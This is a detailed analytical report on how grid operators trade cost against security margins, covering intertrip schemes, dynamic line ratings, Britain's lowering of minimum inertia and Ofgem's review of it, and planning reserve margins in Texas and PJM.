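Britain's first commercial intertrip service of this kind began in April 2022 on the lines between Scotland and England. Industrial News' *National Grid ESO advances constraint management* reported that the operator had contracted 1.7 GW of generation and could disconnect up to 800 MW of it at once. The operator initially expected to save £20 million to £40 million a year. According to NESO's *ESO to deliver consumer savings through early start of new constraint* (2024), the service allowed 367 GWh of extra renewable generation and saved £95.2 million in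 its first year.

That is about £260 for each extra megawatt-hour, a very high figure from a year when gas was unusually expensive. In April 2026, NESO put the total saving since launch at just over £130 million. If the two figures use the same method, the first year produced nearly three-quarters of the total, and the next three averaged about £12 million each. Cheaper gas probably explains some of the decline. The worst bottlenecks may also have moved, since NESO now wants a second scheme further north in Scotland. The four-year average is about £33 million a year, within the original forecast. These are savings to consumers, so they include transfers from generators as well as lower fuel costs.

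The contracts with 15 generators on the Anglo-Scottish lines now run until September 2027, according to NESO's *Constraint Management Intertrip Service*. In East Anglia, NESO has contracted up to 2,970 MW from four units and expects to save about £170 million between July 2026 and September 2029. That is roughly £52 million a year, or 3% of what Britain spent on thermal constraints in 2024–25. Intertrips can reduce only the part of the constraint bill that comes from preparing for faults.

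The French operator, RTE, uses a more flexible kind of automation. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, describes a controller that manages an area of about ten substations on the 63 kV and 90 kV networks, where RTE has to connect more renewable generation. It uses model predictive control, in which a computer calculates a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, measures the result and calculates again. NAZA can therefore correct a response that turns out to be too small, whereas an ordinary intertrip has one prepared response to each fault on its list.

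NAZA acts within seconds and follows targets from the control room, which plans over minutes to days. Separate protective devices act within milliseconds if equipment is in danger. RTE has also used NAZA to manage congestion during Ringo, its battery trial, according to *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future physical infrastructure* (2026). So a grid operator already lets software choose corrective actions by optimisation, without a person approving each one. But engineers wrote the model and the objective, and NAZA controls a fairly small network.

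Germany is building large batteries, known as grid boosters, to provide the response. The planning approval for a 250 MW battery, Regierungspräsidium Stuttgart's *Planfeststellungsbeschluss Netzbooster Kupferzell*, explains the method. When a circuit fails, generators on the sending side of the bottleneck reduce output at once, and the battery supplies the missing power on the receiving side for up to an hour while the operator arranges conventional redispatch to take over. In the two-line example, a 300 MW battery in the city would provide the response in the fourth step, so the operator would not need the extra reserve.

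The operator TenneT plans two 100 MW batteries, one at Audorf in the north and one at Ottenhofen in the south. After a fault, the northern battery would absorb power while the southern one released the same amount, so the pair would not draw on the reserves that keep frequency steady. Netzentwicklungsplan Strom's *Pilotanlage Netzbooster TenneT* (2026) describes the project as moving some of the reserve from the circuits to the batteries. A third operator, Amprion, has ordered five 50 MW units. Amprion will use them in the winter, and their owner, EDF, can sell their services on the market in the summer, according to ESS News' *EDF wins decentralized, dual-use grid booster battery project in Germany* (2025).

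All three projects are late:

| Grid booster | Capacity | First expected | Now planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kupferzell (TransnetBW) | 250 MW | 2025 | 2027 |
| Audorf and Ottenhofen (TenneT) | 2 × 100 MW | 2025 | 2029 |
| Five sites in Bavaria (Amprion) | 5 × 50 MW | 2027 | January 2028 |

The original dates for the first two come from Energy-Storage.news' *Fluence building 250MW ‘Grid Booster’ battery storage system for German TSO TransnetBW* and its report on the TenneT order. The new date for Kupferzell comes from Netzentwicklungsplan Strom's *Netzbooster Pilotanlage Kupferzell*. The planners judged TenneT's pair economic in studies covering 2025 to 2040, but there is no operating experience yet to test that. The potential saving is certainly large, since German congestion management cost €3.08 billion in 2025, according to figures the government gave the Bundestag. But van Leeuwen, Meinerzhagen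 and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Integration kurativer Maßnahmen in das Engpassmanagement im deutschen Übertragungsnetz* that a realistic estimate has to allow for the practical limits of operating a grid. TenneT's pilot is partly meant to explore those limits, including how reliable the batteries are, how they fit with existing protection and how other plant takes over from them.

North American operators call such automation remedial action schemes and have relied on it for decades, especially in the west, where long lines carry power to distant cities. NERC's rules require the schemes' owners to analyse each operation and each failure to operate. But a scheme can also do harm when it works as designed. On 8 September 2011, the loss of a line from Arizona shifted San Diego's imports onto lines from the north. An automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant disconnected those lines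 when the flow exceeded its setting, and the city blacked out. The two-line calculation leaves out this kind of event, as would a failure rate that counts only missed operations.

### Static, ambient-adjusted and dynamic ratings

The other method leaves the response to faults alone and changes the rating. A line reaches a steady temperature when it loses heat as fast as it gains it. At the highest temperature the line may reach, the largest permissible current I satisfies

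I²R + qₛ = q꜀ + qᵣ

where R is the resistance of the line, qₛ is heat from the sun, q꜀ is heat that the air carries away and qᵣ is heat that the line radiates. The right-hand side grows when the air is colder or the wind stronger, and the line can then carry more.

A static rating assumes fixed weather, usually a hot day with little wind, for a whole season or year. An ambient-adjusted rating follows the air temperature, typically hour by hour, but keeps a cautious assumption about wind. A dynamic rating also uses wind and sunshine, or sensors that measure the line's temperature or sag.

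A rough calculation shows how much the weather can raise a line's rating. Suppose a line may reach 75°C and its static rating assumes air at 35°C, a difference of 40 degrees. On a 15°C day the difference is 60 degrees. If cooling is proportional to the difference and the sun's heat is negligible, the line can shed 1.5 times as much heat. Heating depends on the square of the current, so the current can be √1.5 times as large, an increase of about 22%. Wind can have a larger effect. Moving air removes heat roughly in proportion to the square root of its speed, so four times the wind speed doubles that part of the cooling and allows up to 40% more current.

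Dynamic ratings are particularly useful for wind power, because lines near a wind farm often get extra cooling when it produces most. But a sheltered valley along the route can be still while the turbines are turning, and the hottest section limits the whole line. Dynamic ratings can also be lower than static ones, on a day hotter or calmer than the engineers assumed. The operator then loses capacity that was unsafe to use in those conditions.

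In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) required ambient-adjusted ratings in Order 881, issued in December 2021. Transmission providers must use them for service over the next ten days and update them at least hourly. The order also requires separate emergency ratings, which corrective action after a fault depends on. FERC set a deadline of July 2025 but gave several regional operators more time because they had to change their market software. It did not require dynamic ratings, but regional operators must be able to accept them.

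PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania began using sensor-based ratings in daily operations in 2022 and reported much lower congestion costs on the lines that used them. A drop on one line is weak evidence of an equal overall saving, because fuel prices and the weather change from year to year, and once that line can carry more, the next line may become the bottleneck. A better method is to rerun the market calculation, changing only the ratings. Potomac Economics, which monitors the market in the American Midwest, has long used such estimates to argue that better ratings would reduce congestion costs there.

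In Britain, all three owners of transmission lines have committed to dynamic ratings, and NESO expects to finish adapting its control room in 2027–28. NESO projects that dynamic ratings could save consumers up to £400 million in 2030, according to Energy Market Price (2026). That would be 5% of the £8 billion in constraint costs projected for the same year, and a tenth of what building new lines faster might save. Both the £400 million and £8 billion projections may be too high.

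Ratings that follow the weather help only where heat, rather than voltage or stability, limits the flow. NESO's new Scottish scheme includes a 200-millisecond trip for stability, which suggests that heat is not the only limit there.

### What the two methods release together

In the two-line example, weather that raises every rating by 20% has this effect:

| Method | Flow allowed | Hourly saving |
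|---|---|---|
| Preventive action, static ratings | 1,000 MW | – |
| Preventive action, weather-based ratings | 1,200 MW | £8,000 |
| Corrective action, static ratings | 1,300 MW | £12,000 |
| Both | 1,560 MW | £22,400 |

Automatic action after a fault and weather-based line ratings save more together than the sum of their separate savings, because accounting for the weather raises a line's short-term rating as well as its continuous one. The 200 MW from weather-based ratings comes from measuring the weather instead of assuming it, and needs no extra reserve or action after a fault. The rest depends on an automatic response that cuts 360 MW in time after a fault. Fixed rules and a reliable communication link may be enough for that.

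Much of the remaining difficulty is knowing the state of the grid. *A Vision to Enhance Transmission Security* (Vrettos, Hohmann and Zima, 2021) describes how the Swiss operator Swissgrid checks security every 15 minutes for the next four hours. Its engineers then choose between preventive and corrective measures, largely from experience. On 20 May 2019, heavy exports coincided with late changes in generation and with outages on local networks that Swissgrid did not know about. One part of the 220 kV network was overloaded, and several others no longer met the N-1 rule. The forecasting tool did not predict this in time because its model left out the local networks. Even a reliable intertrip could have been set for the wrong amount if it had been armed using that forecast.

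Better data would help here, with or without a new controller. In early 2020, Swissgrid's forecasts of net demand were typically off by about a tenth for the country as a whole, but by about a third at the median substation. An operator who knows local flows that poorly has good reason to leave extra room on the lines.

With both methods in use, the N-1 rule still costs £17,600 an hour in the example, because the city's own generators have to supply the last 440 MW. A faster response could reduce this cost further, but only as far as batteries and reserves can replace the generation it disconnects.

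## Reserves and inertia held against a sudden loss of supply

Operators hold fast reserves and inertia mainly to cover the sudden failure of a large power station or a cable importing power. Britain has deliberately lowered its minimum inertia, and the operator, the regulator and an outside reviewer have all published their reasoning. This is probably the best-documented case of an operator giving up part of a safety margin.

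### The first seconds after a power station fails

After a power station fails, the remaining machines make up the shortfall from their stored energy and slow down. That energy depends on the square of their speed, which means that a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of the stored energy. The frequency therefore starts to fall at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power in gigawatts and E is the stored energy in GVA.s. NESO expects the largest single loss to reach 1.8 GW once Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station, connects to the grid. With 140 GVA.s of inertia, the rate would be 50 × 1.8 / 280, or 0.32 Hz per second.

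| Inertia before the loss | 140 GVA.s | 120 GVA.s | 102 GVA.s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rate of fall | 0.32 Hz/s | 0.375 Hz/s | 0.44 Hz/s |
| Rate if the failed unit takes 12 GVA.s with it | 0.35 Hz/s | 0.42 Hz/s | 0.50 Hz/s |
| Time from 50 Hz to 49.2 Hz with no response, at the second rate | 2.3 s | 1.9 s | 1.6 s |

A failed unit no longer contributes its own inertia, so the second row is more realistic. In its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, NESO calculated that 90 GVA.s would limit the rate of change of frequency to 0.5 Hz per second after a 1.8 GW loss, then added 12 GVA.s for the failed unit to reach 102.

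The rate matters because many small generators on local networks have protection that disconnects them when the frequency changes too quickly, which can mean that a generator has been cut off from the main grid. But if the whole country's frequency is falling, the protection removes more supply and makes the fall worse. An industry programme helped owners change these settings, and most are now at 1 Hz per second. NESO calculates that, with 102 GVA.s of inertia, only a sudden loss of about 3.3 GW would reach that rate. NESO still allows for 383 MW of generators with settings of 0.5 Hz per second or lower. It believes less than half of that capacity still has those settings, and the rest covers uncertainty and generators whose owners have not formally reported a change.

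### What a battery can replace

NESO buys a fast reserve called Dynamic Containment a day ahead, and batteries currently provide all of it. A battery must begin responding within 0.55 seconds of measuring a change in frequency, and must reach full output within one second if the fall is deep enough to require it.

A simplified calculation shows how this makes up for lower inertia. Suppose 1.8 GW of batteries do nothing for 0.55 seconds after a 1.8 GW loss, then raise their output steadily to full power at one second. Frequency falls at the full initial rate during the delay and at half that rate, on average, while output rises, so the total fall is the initial rate multiplied by 0.775 seconds. Starting from 50 Hz, and using the rates in the second row of the table, frequency would reach 49.73 Hz with 140 GVA.s of inertia and 49.61 Hz with 102 GVA.s. Real batteries adjust their output to the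 depth of the fall, so frequency would go somewhat lower in both cases, but the lower inertia still lowers the minimum by only about a tenth of a hertz.

Suppose that 2 GW fails and the batteries still provide 1.8 GW. After the first second, the grid remains 0.2 GW short. Frequency keeps falling by about 0.06 Hz per second with 90 GVA.s of inertia left, or about 0.04 Hz per second with 128 GVA.s. The extra inertia slows the fall, but only more power or less demand can stop it. An operator therefore has to size fast reserve to the largest loss it intends the grid to survive, and hold enough inertia to give that reserve time to act.

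Bell points out that an empty battery can't help again until it recharges, whereas a spinning machine keeps releasing energy as long as it stays connected, even at very low frequencies. NESO requires batteries to start each contracted period with a minimum amount of energy and to replace the energy they deliver. Bell is less worried about the faster initial fall in frequency, because the protection on small generators also takes time to measure it.

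### The cut from 140 to 120 GVA.s

Inertia is expensive when the market leaves too few spinning machines running. NESO then pays gas plants to run at low output and wind farms to cut theirs to make room. According to Bell, NESO assumes in its model that each gas plant supplies 250 MW, at £112.50 per megawatt-hour for the gas and £42.50 for the reduction in wind. Each plant therefore costs £38,750 an hour, whether or not anything fails. At other times, meeting the minimum inertia requirement costs nothing. On 14 March 2025, for example, the grid had 276 GVA.s without any special action.

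In June 2023, Ofgem approved a reduction in minimum national inertia from 140 to 120 GVA.s. NESO delayed it after voltage and current began to oscillate on parts of the network that summer, then lowered the minimum to 130 in February 2024 and 120 that June. By the end of 2024, frequency had not stayed outside its statutory limits for 60 seconds or more. Further oscillations occurred in Scotland, one when national inertia was only 125.6 GVA.s. NESO found no correlation between the oscillations and national inertia, but it accepts that low local inertia, which a national minimum does not prevent, can make such problems worse.

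NESO calculated a one-year saving of £258 million from this cut. Its modelled costs for the year were £524 million with a minimum of 140 GVA.s and £266 million with 120. A separate estimate, based on actual balancing prices, put the saving at over £200 million by January 2025. Both figures depend on an estimate of what NESO would have spent under the old rule. They leave out the cost of changing the small generators' protection, although the cut would have been riskier without that change. They also include transfers to generators as well as fuel costs.

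The model puts the cost of maintaining 120 GVA.s at £196 million a year, or about £16 million a month. The accounts show that NESO spent only £0.4 million in March 2026. Inertia varies with the season, so one month is not conclusive, but it suggests that the remaining cost, and therefore the next saving, could be smaller than the model indicates.

New equipment will also change the cost. *NESO announces new battery and stability deals targeting $11bn saving* (Pattanaik, 2026) reports contracts for six synchronous condensers (spinning machines that supply inertia without generating power) and two batteries with controls designed to stabilise the grid. If inertia became cheaper, lowering the minimum requirement would save less. But NESO's *Operability Strategy Report* describes inertia continuing to fall as fossil-fuel plants run less, so the operator will have to buy it more often.

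### The proposal for 102 GVA.s

In 2025 NESO proposed lowering the minimum inertia again, to 102 GVA.s, and increasing the Dynamic Containment it holds beyond what the largest single loss requires from 100 MW to 200 MW. It estimated that the lower inertia would save up to £96 million a year, but forecast a saving of £67 million for 2026–27.

The model combines the cost of inertia and reserve with the risks of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz, which NESO aims to stay above after any single loss, and below 48.8 Hz, where automatic disconnection begins.

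| Policy | Annual cost | Below 49.2 Hz | Below 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GVA.s | £524 million | Once in 7.4 years | Once in 26.1 years |
| 120 GVA.s | £266 million | Once in 7.3 years | Once in 25.9 years |
| 102 GVA.s | £170 million | Once in 7.2 years | Once in 25.8 years |
| 102 GVA.s with 100 MW extra response | £172 million | Once in 13 years | Once in 29 years |
| 102 GVA.s with 200 MW extra response | £173 million | Once in 23 years | Once in 30 years |

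The first three rows differ so little because NESO buys slightly more battery response as inertia falls. Lowering inertia from 120 to 102 GVA.s requires only about £22,000 a year of extra response. Taken literally, the model implies that the reduction saves £96 million a year and leads to one extra disconnection of customers in about 11,000 years. The inputs are far too uncertain for that precision, but it is hard to see how the extra inertia could have been good value.

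Ofgem compares a risk of once in 23 years under the proposed policy with once in 7.3 years at 120 GVA.s. The 7.3-year figure leaves out the 100 MW of extra response that NESO already held. Compared with NESO's actual practice, the improvement was probably from about once in 13 years to once in 23.

Those figures depend much more on how often several power stations fail together than on inertia. After reviewing events from 2019 to 2024, NESO raised its assumed rate of fairly large multiple failures from once in 20 years to 0.73 a year. This increased the estimated risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz, before any extra response, from once in 27 years to once in 7.3 years, although the grid itself had not changed. On 14 March 2025 three units failed almost together and removed about 1.8 GW, which makes the higher rate more credible.

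The estimated risk of disconnection also depends on an assumption about how often very large multiple failures happen. These failures, often over 2 GW, would take frequency below 48.8 Hz even with the extra response. NESO assumes they happen once in 30 years, so the once-in-30-years result in the last row largely repeats an input. NESO calls the assumption cautious because its statistical estimate was once in 272 years. But Britain has had two automatic low-frequency disconnections since 1990, in 2008 and 2019, or about one every 17 or 18 years. That rate is probably too high for today's grid, since both happened before Dynamic Containment existed, and two events are too few to establish a reliable rate.

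The extra response costs little in total, but its value is less obvious than that of the inertia cut. An extra 200 MW costs £3.2 million a year and reduces the modelled rate of disconnection from once in 26 years to once in 30, or roughly £600 million for each disconnection avoided. If lost supply is valued at £20,000 per megawatt-hour, a disconnection would have to lose 30,000 MWh, or 30,000 MW for an hour, to match that cost. NESO had other reasons to buy the response: falls below 49.2 Hz would become rarer, and more companies might build batteries before Hinkley Point C increases the largest loss.

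NESO decided against covering every multiple failure in the model. It estimated that covering them all would cost £20 million a year, but doing so would at times have required up to 3 GW of Dynamic Containment, far more than the market could supply.

### Bell's review and the first decision

Four members of the panel that oversees the British security standard voted for the proposal and three abstained. Ofgem then held a consultation, in which six respondents were in favour and nine against. According to Regen (2025), the Electricity Storage Network, which has an interest in the market for battery services, supported the change. Opponents pointed to recent incidents on the grid and wanted clearer evidence that NESO's simulations were accurate.

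In the review Ofgem commissioned, Bell agreed that Britain could probably reduce inertia without excessive risk, but thought NESO had not published enough to give others confidence in its figures. He could not say whether once in 23 years was a reasonable estimate, because NESO had not presented the probabilities in a form he could check.

Some of Bell's criticisms concerned NESO's simulation, which models a single frequency for the whole country. Frequency can differ between regions in the first moments after a fault, so some generators may disconnect in one area but not in another. Bell thought a single-frequency model was useful if its assumptions allowed cautiously for such effects, but the published documents did not make clear whether they did. Nor did they make clear whether NESO had allowed cautiously for the inertia in customers' equipment and small generators, for which it used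 one factor under all conditions.

The comparisons with past events were also limited. NESO simulated three incidents, and Bell found that the match was close for March 2025 and quite close for December 2023. For the power cut of 9 August 2019, the simulated frequency differed noticeably from the recorded one. That simulation was not a proper test of the model, because NESO had assumed today's reserves instead of those available at the time.

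NESO had also hired the consultancy Accenture to check its work. Accenture tested whether NESO had followed its own process, but not whether the methods and data were sound. Bell thought this check added little value.

Ofgem declined to approve the proposal on 12 December 2025, in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2025). It accepted the general method of balancing cost against risk, but said it had "not been able to form an opinion" without more detail on the assumptions. It asked for evidence that the simulations matched reality, a clearer account of the probabilities, a review of the battery market and a revised plan for introducing the change. The decision letter itself put the risk under the existing policy at once in 23 years, which suggests how difficult the figures were to follow.

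### The evidence that Ofgem accepted

NESO replied in March 2026 with its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026). It again compared the simulation with the frequency recorded on 14 March 2025, and explained that the control room uses the same model every day. A second consultancy, Industrial Systems and Control, had rebuilt the simulation in different software and obtained the same results. This is good evidence that NESO programmed its equations correctly, but it doesn't test whether they describe the grid well at 102 GVA.s. The March 2025 event is only indirect evidence about that, because it occurred at 276 GVA.s.

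NESO simulates a sudden loss of supply using cautious assumptions, which make its model less likely to understate the fall in frequency. Each simulation starts at 49.85 Hz with some reserve already in use, although Bell reported that frequency was above this level 99.4% of the time between January and November 2025. For the inertia of customers' equipment and small generators, NESO uses a value that was exceeded in about 95% of past events. It also assumes that all batteries respond as slowly as their contracts permit, and that units in a multiple failure disconnect at the same instant instead of seconds apart. It leaves out an automatic response that newer generators and batteries must provide below 49.5 Hz if they have spare capacity. These assumptions don't remove the uncertainty about how often large failures happen.

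To make sure the batteries would respond, NESO relied on tests before they enter the market, measurements of their output 20 times a second and penalties for poor performance. Nobody offered a mathematical proof. NESO published the response of one anonymous battery in June 2025, which was close to the fastest that the contract allows, and said that this was typical of the market. Bell had asked for evidence from a wide range of conditions, and one example provides little of that. NESO also acknowledged that batteries had no common standard for measuring frequency, and that a slow measurement could delay the response.

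Ofgem has since approved a new penalty for providers that mark a battery as out of service without being instructed to, according to ESS News' *Ofgem approves rule changes for UK frequency response markets* (2026). Under the earlier rules, doing this could protect a provider from a penalty for failing to respond.

NESO had originally proposed waiting at least five weeks between two reductions. The revised plan was to go to 110 GVA.s for at least ten weeks, together with the extra response, and then to 102 GVA.s for at least another ten. Ten weeks would give every control-room shift team two separate weeks with the lower minimum. To complete either stage, NESO would need to:

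- find normal seasonal patterns in everyday frequency deviations
- compare the model with at least one major frequency event at low inertia
- operate for at least 20 half-hour periods within the new range of inertia
- investigate any unexpected behaviour and check that the battery market had supplied enough response.

NESO could extend a stage if it had too little evidence, and would return to the previous minimum if a significant risk appeared.

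The trial is a much better test of the model than of the risk estimate. If frequency falls below 49.2 Hz once in 23 years, the chance of seeing this in ten weeks is less than 1%, so its absence would prove very little. But a smaller disturbance at low inertia would provide the comparison that the March 2025 event could not. The required 20 half-hour periods amount to only ten hours of operation.

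Ofgem approved the proposal on 28 May 2026. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) says that the supplementary report explained the assumptions well enough, and lists the simulation evidence and the longer trial among the additions. The proposed minimum and the extra 200 MW were the same as in December, and only the published evidence and the pace of the reduction had changed.

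NESO submitted its original report on 16 May 2025, so the decision took just over a year. Better documentation at the start would have cost much less than the delay. If NESO's estimated saving of £96 million a year was right, the delay may have cost nearly that much, minus any savings NESO would have missed anyway by reducing inertia in stages.

Some of Bell's concerns remain. Automatic disconnection at 48.8 Hz is the last defence against frequency collapse, but it also cuts off small generators connected to the same local networks, which partly defeats its purpose. The last full review of the scheme was in 2001, when Britain had far fewer of these generators. NESO plans to begin another in 2026 and expects it to run into 2027.

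## Spare generating capacity held years ahead

Fast reserves and inertia cover the sudden loss of a power station. The planning reserve margin, which planners set years ahead, covers slower shortages, such as a freezing evening with little wind when the fleet is too small to meet demand.

### From simulated shortages to a percentage

Most North American planners aim for no more than one shortage in ten years, or an average of 0.1 a year. They convert this standard into a percentage margin by simulating a future year thousands of times. Carden and Dombrowsky (2021), in *Estimation of the Market Equilibrium and Economically Optimal Reserve Margins*, did this for ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. They combined hourly weather from 40 past years with five possible errors in the demand forecast and 50 random patterns of breakdowns, which gave 10,000 versions of 2024. A day counted as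 a shortage if demand plus a minimum reserve of 1,000 MW exceeded available capacity in any hour. They repeated the simulations at eight levels of capacity. The required margin is the one at which the average falls to 0.1 shortages a year.

The percentage also depends on how planners count wind, solar and batteries. In the 2021 study, ERCOT's rules counted 76% of solar capacity, between 16% and 63% of wind capacity depending on location, and no battery capacity. A single earlier forecast of power plants and demand gave a margin of 11.8% under the 2018 rules and 13.0% under the 2020 rules. Margins from different years are therefore hard to compare, and the expected number of shortages is a better guide.

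Even that number doesn't reflect how large or long a shortage is. A shortage of 100 MW for one hour counts the same as one of 20,000 MW for half a day.

### The economic optimum

Suppose that one more megawatt of capacity costs c a year, that the value of lost load is V per megawatt-hour, and that the grid is short for an expected H hours a year. The extra megawatt supplies H megawatt-hours to people who would otherwise have lost power, a benefit of V × H. Building more is worthwhile while V × H exceeds c. Each addition reduces H, so the total cost is lowest where

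c = V × H, or H = c / V

If capacity costs $100,000 per megawatt-year and lost load is worth $20,000 per megawatt-hour, the combined cost of capacity and shortages is lowest when the grid is short for 5 hours a year. The one-in-ten standard allows one shortage every ten years, so if each lasts three hours, the grid is short for an average of only 0.3 hours a year. At that level, another megawatt of capacity would cost $100,000 a year and prevent about 0.3 MWh of lost load, which breaks even only if lost load is worth about $333,000 per megawatt-hour, nearly 17 times the assumed value.

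The formula leaves out the other benefits of a power station. If the extra megawatt also saves $40,000 a year in fuel and emergency measures, its net cost is $60,000, the optimum is 3 hours, and the one-in-ten standard implies a value of $200,000. Carden and Dombrowsky point out that extra plant can be worth more than its own output during a shortage, because it leaves more energy in batteries for the worst hours.

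### What the Texas studies found

The consultancy Brattle used a full market simulation to estimate the optimal reserve margin for Texas. *Estimating the Economically Optimal Reserve Margin in ERCOT* (Newell, Spees and colleagues, 2014) found that a margin of 10.2% gave the lowest total cost, while the one-in-ten standard required 14.1%. Allowing for uncertainty, *Brattle Economists Analyze Economically-Optimal Planning Reserve Margin for Texas Power Market* (Newell, Pfeifenberger and colleagues) gives ranges of 9–11% for the lowest-cost margin and 13–15% for the margin the standard requires.

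Raising the margin from the optimal 10.2% to the standard's 14.1% would have added only about $100 million a year to total costs of more than $35 billion. Users would have paid about $3.2 billion a year for capacity, but lower energy prices would have offset $2.8 billion of that. The net increase would have been about $400 million a year over what they would have paid at the 11.5% margin that the market was likely to support anyway.

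By 2021 the estimated optimum was 11.0%. Carden and Dombrowsky expected the market to settle at 12.25%, with 0.5 shortages a year, five times as many as the one-in-ten standard allows.

ERCOT (2024) then simulated the grid of 2026 with different amounts of new gas turbine capacity:

| Turbines added | Shortages a year | Energy not supplied | Annual system cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 4,214 MWh | $12.26 billion |
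| 371 MW | 0.111 | 3,826 MWh | $12.25 billion |
| 1,484 MW | 0.096 | 3,075 MWh | $12.26 billion |
| 3,339 MW | 0.073 | 2,074 MWh | $12.33 billion |
| 7,420 MW | 0.037 | 732 MWh | $12.54 billion |

The cheapest case is close to the one-in-ten standard, but this supports the standard less than it seems to, because ERCOT's system cost includes what users pay for electricity in the market rather than what it costs to produce. Extra generating capacity lowers the market price, so part of the apparent saving is a transfer from generators to users.

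The published figures allow a rough correction. ERCOT assumed that turbines cost $119,000 per megawatt-year and valued lost load at $25,000 per megawatt-hour. Adding 3,339 megawatts therefore costs $397 million a year and avoids 2,140 megawatt-hours of lost load, or about $186,000 per megawatt-hour avoided. Market payments fall by about $281 million. Even if that whole reduction were a real fuel saving, each megawatt-hour avoided would cost about $54,000, more than twice ERCOT's value. By the same reasoning, reducing shortages from 0.096 to 0.037 a year costs between $140,000 and $300,000 per megawatt-hour avoided. The one-in-ten standard still looks stricter than the economic optimum, as it did in 2014.

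### Present requirements and what they cost

Texas long used a non-binding target reserve margin of 13.75%. In July 2026 ERCOT submitted provisional replacements of 22% for summer and 20% for winter (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026, *Supply Analysis Working Group (SAWG) July 2026 Update to WMS*). The state now has criteria for the size and length of shortages as well as their frequency. *Supply Analysis Working Group (SAWG) February 2025 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026) reports a trial assessment in which the 2026 grid needed another 15 GW of "perfect capacity", meaning plant that never fails, to meet all three criteria.

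At ERCOT's $119,000 per megawatt-year, 15 GW would cost $1.8 billion a year. It would cost $4.4 billion at the $293,000 that Newell, Thompson and colleagues estimated in *ERCOT CONE for 2026*. Their estimate is for the small, flexible turbines that developers were building in Texas, which cost nearly twice as much per megawatt as a single large one. Texans do not currently pay either total, and the state would need somewhat more than 15 GW of turbines because they sometimes fail.

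PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and in Washington, DC, does require capacity and buys most of it by auction. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results:

| Delivery year | Margin required | Margin procured | Price per MW-day | Capacity bought × price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $29 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $270 | $14.7 billion |
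| 2026/27 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $329 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $333 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $325 | $16.4 billion |

The total rose more than sevenfold while the margin shrank. PJM had never missed its requirement between the start of the auctions in 2007 and the one in December 2025, and it missed again in July 2026, by 6,831 MW. (PJM counts capacity here after a discount for the times when plant is likely to be unavailable.)

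About $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion pays for spare capacity. The auction pays the same price for every megawatt, including those needed to meet the expected peak, and with a margin of 14.7%, about 13% of the capacity is spare. Some users also have long-term contracts or their own power plants, which protect them from the auction price.

A price cap held down the total cost in July. According to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*, PJM officials said the price would otherwise have been about $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, the same capacity would have cost around $28 billion. But only 1,277 MW of the capacity on offer went unsold, so the higher price would mostly have transferred money from users to existing generators, and PJM would still have missed the requirement. Over several years, the higher price might have attracted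 new power stations, and PJM warns that the cap can reduce investment.

### Reasons to hold more than the optimum

An optimum based on averages gives no extra weight to bad years. ERCOT calculated that the cheapest grid for a one-in-20 year would have 5.2 GW more capacity than the one-in-ten standard requires, at an additional cost of $618 million a year. Paying that to limit losses in bad years is like buying fire insurance. Total costs also rise faster below the optimum than above it, so when planners are unsure, building slightly too much costs less than building slightly too little.

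A fixed value of lost load also understates the harm from very large shortages. ERCOT estimated that it could rotate power cuts among users up to about 19 GW. In a larger shortage, some people would stay without power until it ended. In simulations of a grid averaging 0.1 shortages a year, the largest shortage was 22.4 GW. Most of the risk in that model comes in winter, when losing heating for a whole night is much worse than losing it for an hour.

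Cold weather can also disable many power stations at once. Suppose a grid has 100 stations, each out of action 5% of the time. If they fail independently, 15 or more will almost never be out together. But if a cold spell raises each station's chance of failure to 20%, 20 will be out on average. Carden and Dombrowsky stated in a footnote that they had not modelled such simultaneous failures in extreme winter weather, or problems with gas supply. Their report is dated 15 January 2021. A month later, Winter Storm Uri froze gas wells and power stations across Texas, and millions of people lost power, many for days.

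ERCOT's later studies include these failures, but the amount of new capacity they find necessary depends heavily on how often planners expect another Uri. Using only the latest 15 years of weather, instead of 42, nearly tripled the new capacity needed to meet the one-in-ten standard. The shorter record implies that a storm like Uri comes once in 15 years, while ERCOT considers once in 100 more realistic. Protecting existing plants from the cold is an alternative to building more. Each percentage-point improvement in that protection reduced the need for new turbines by about 3%. Texas got through another major storm in January 2026 without rotating power cuts, according to Texas RE (2026), the regional reliability body, but one storm is weak evidence of how the grid will perform in the next.

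Demand from data centres is a more doubtful reason to build. ERCOT's preliminary 2026 forecast, compiled from local utilities' plans, put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032. The peak in May 2026 was 78 GW. ERCOT (2026) reported that few in the industry found the forecast credible, and the state regulator ordered a new one based on projects that had advanced further. In August, officials said a pause on new data-centre connections could also affect the new forecast, as Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

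With a margin of 22%, every 10 GW of forecast demand requires 12.2 GW of capacity, which costs about $1.5 billion a year at ERCOT's turbine price. If the forecast data centres never connect, users may pay for that capacity for decades. The grid runs short if they do connect and the capacity hasn't been built. Raising the percentage margin is a poor way to handle a forecast error this large, and making some of the new demand interruptible would be cheaper.

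### Where better control could help

A real-time controller can do little to reduce the planning margin because it cannot supply energy from plants that do not exist. If demand is 100 GW and only 95 GW of plant is working, supply will be 5 GW short however the controller sets the generators. The exception is plants whose output is limited by a congested line. ERCOT's monthly risk estimates, for example, account for coastal wind power that cannot be exported from South Texas, and a controller that let the lines carry more could deliver some of it.

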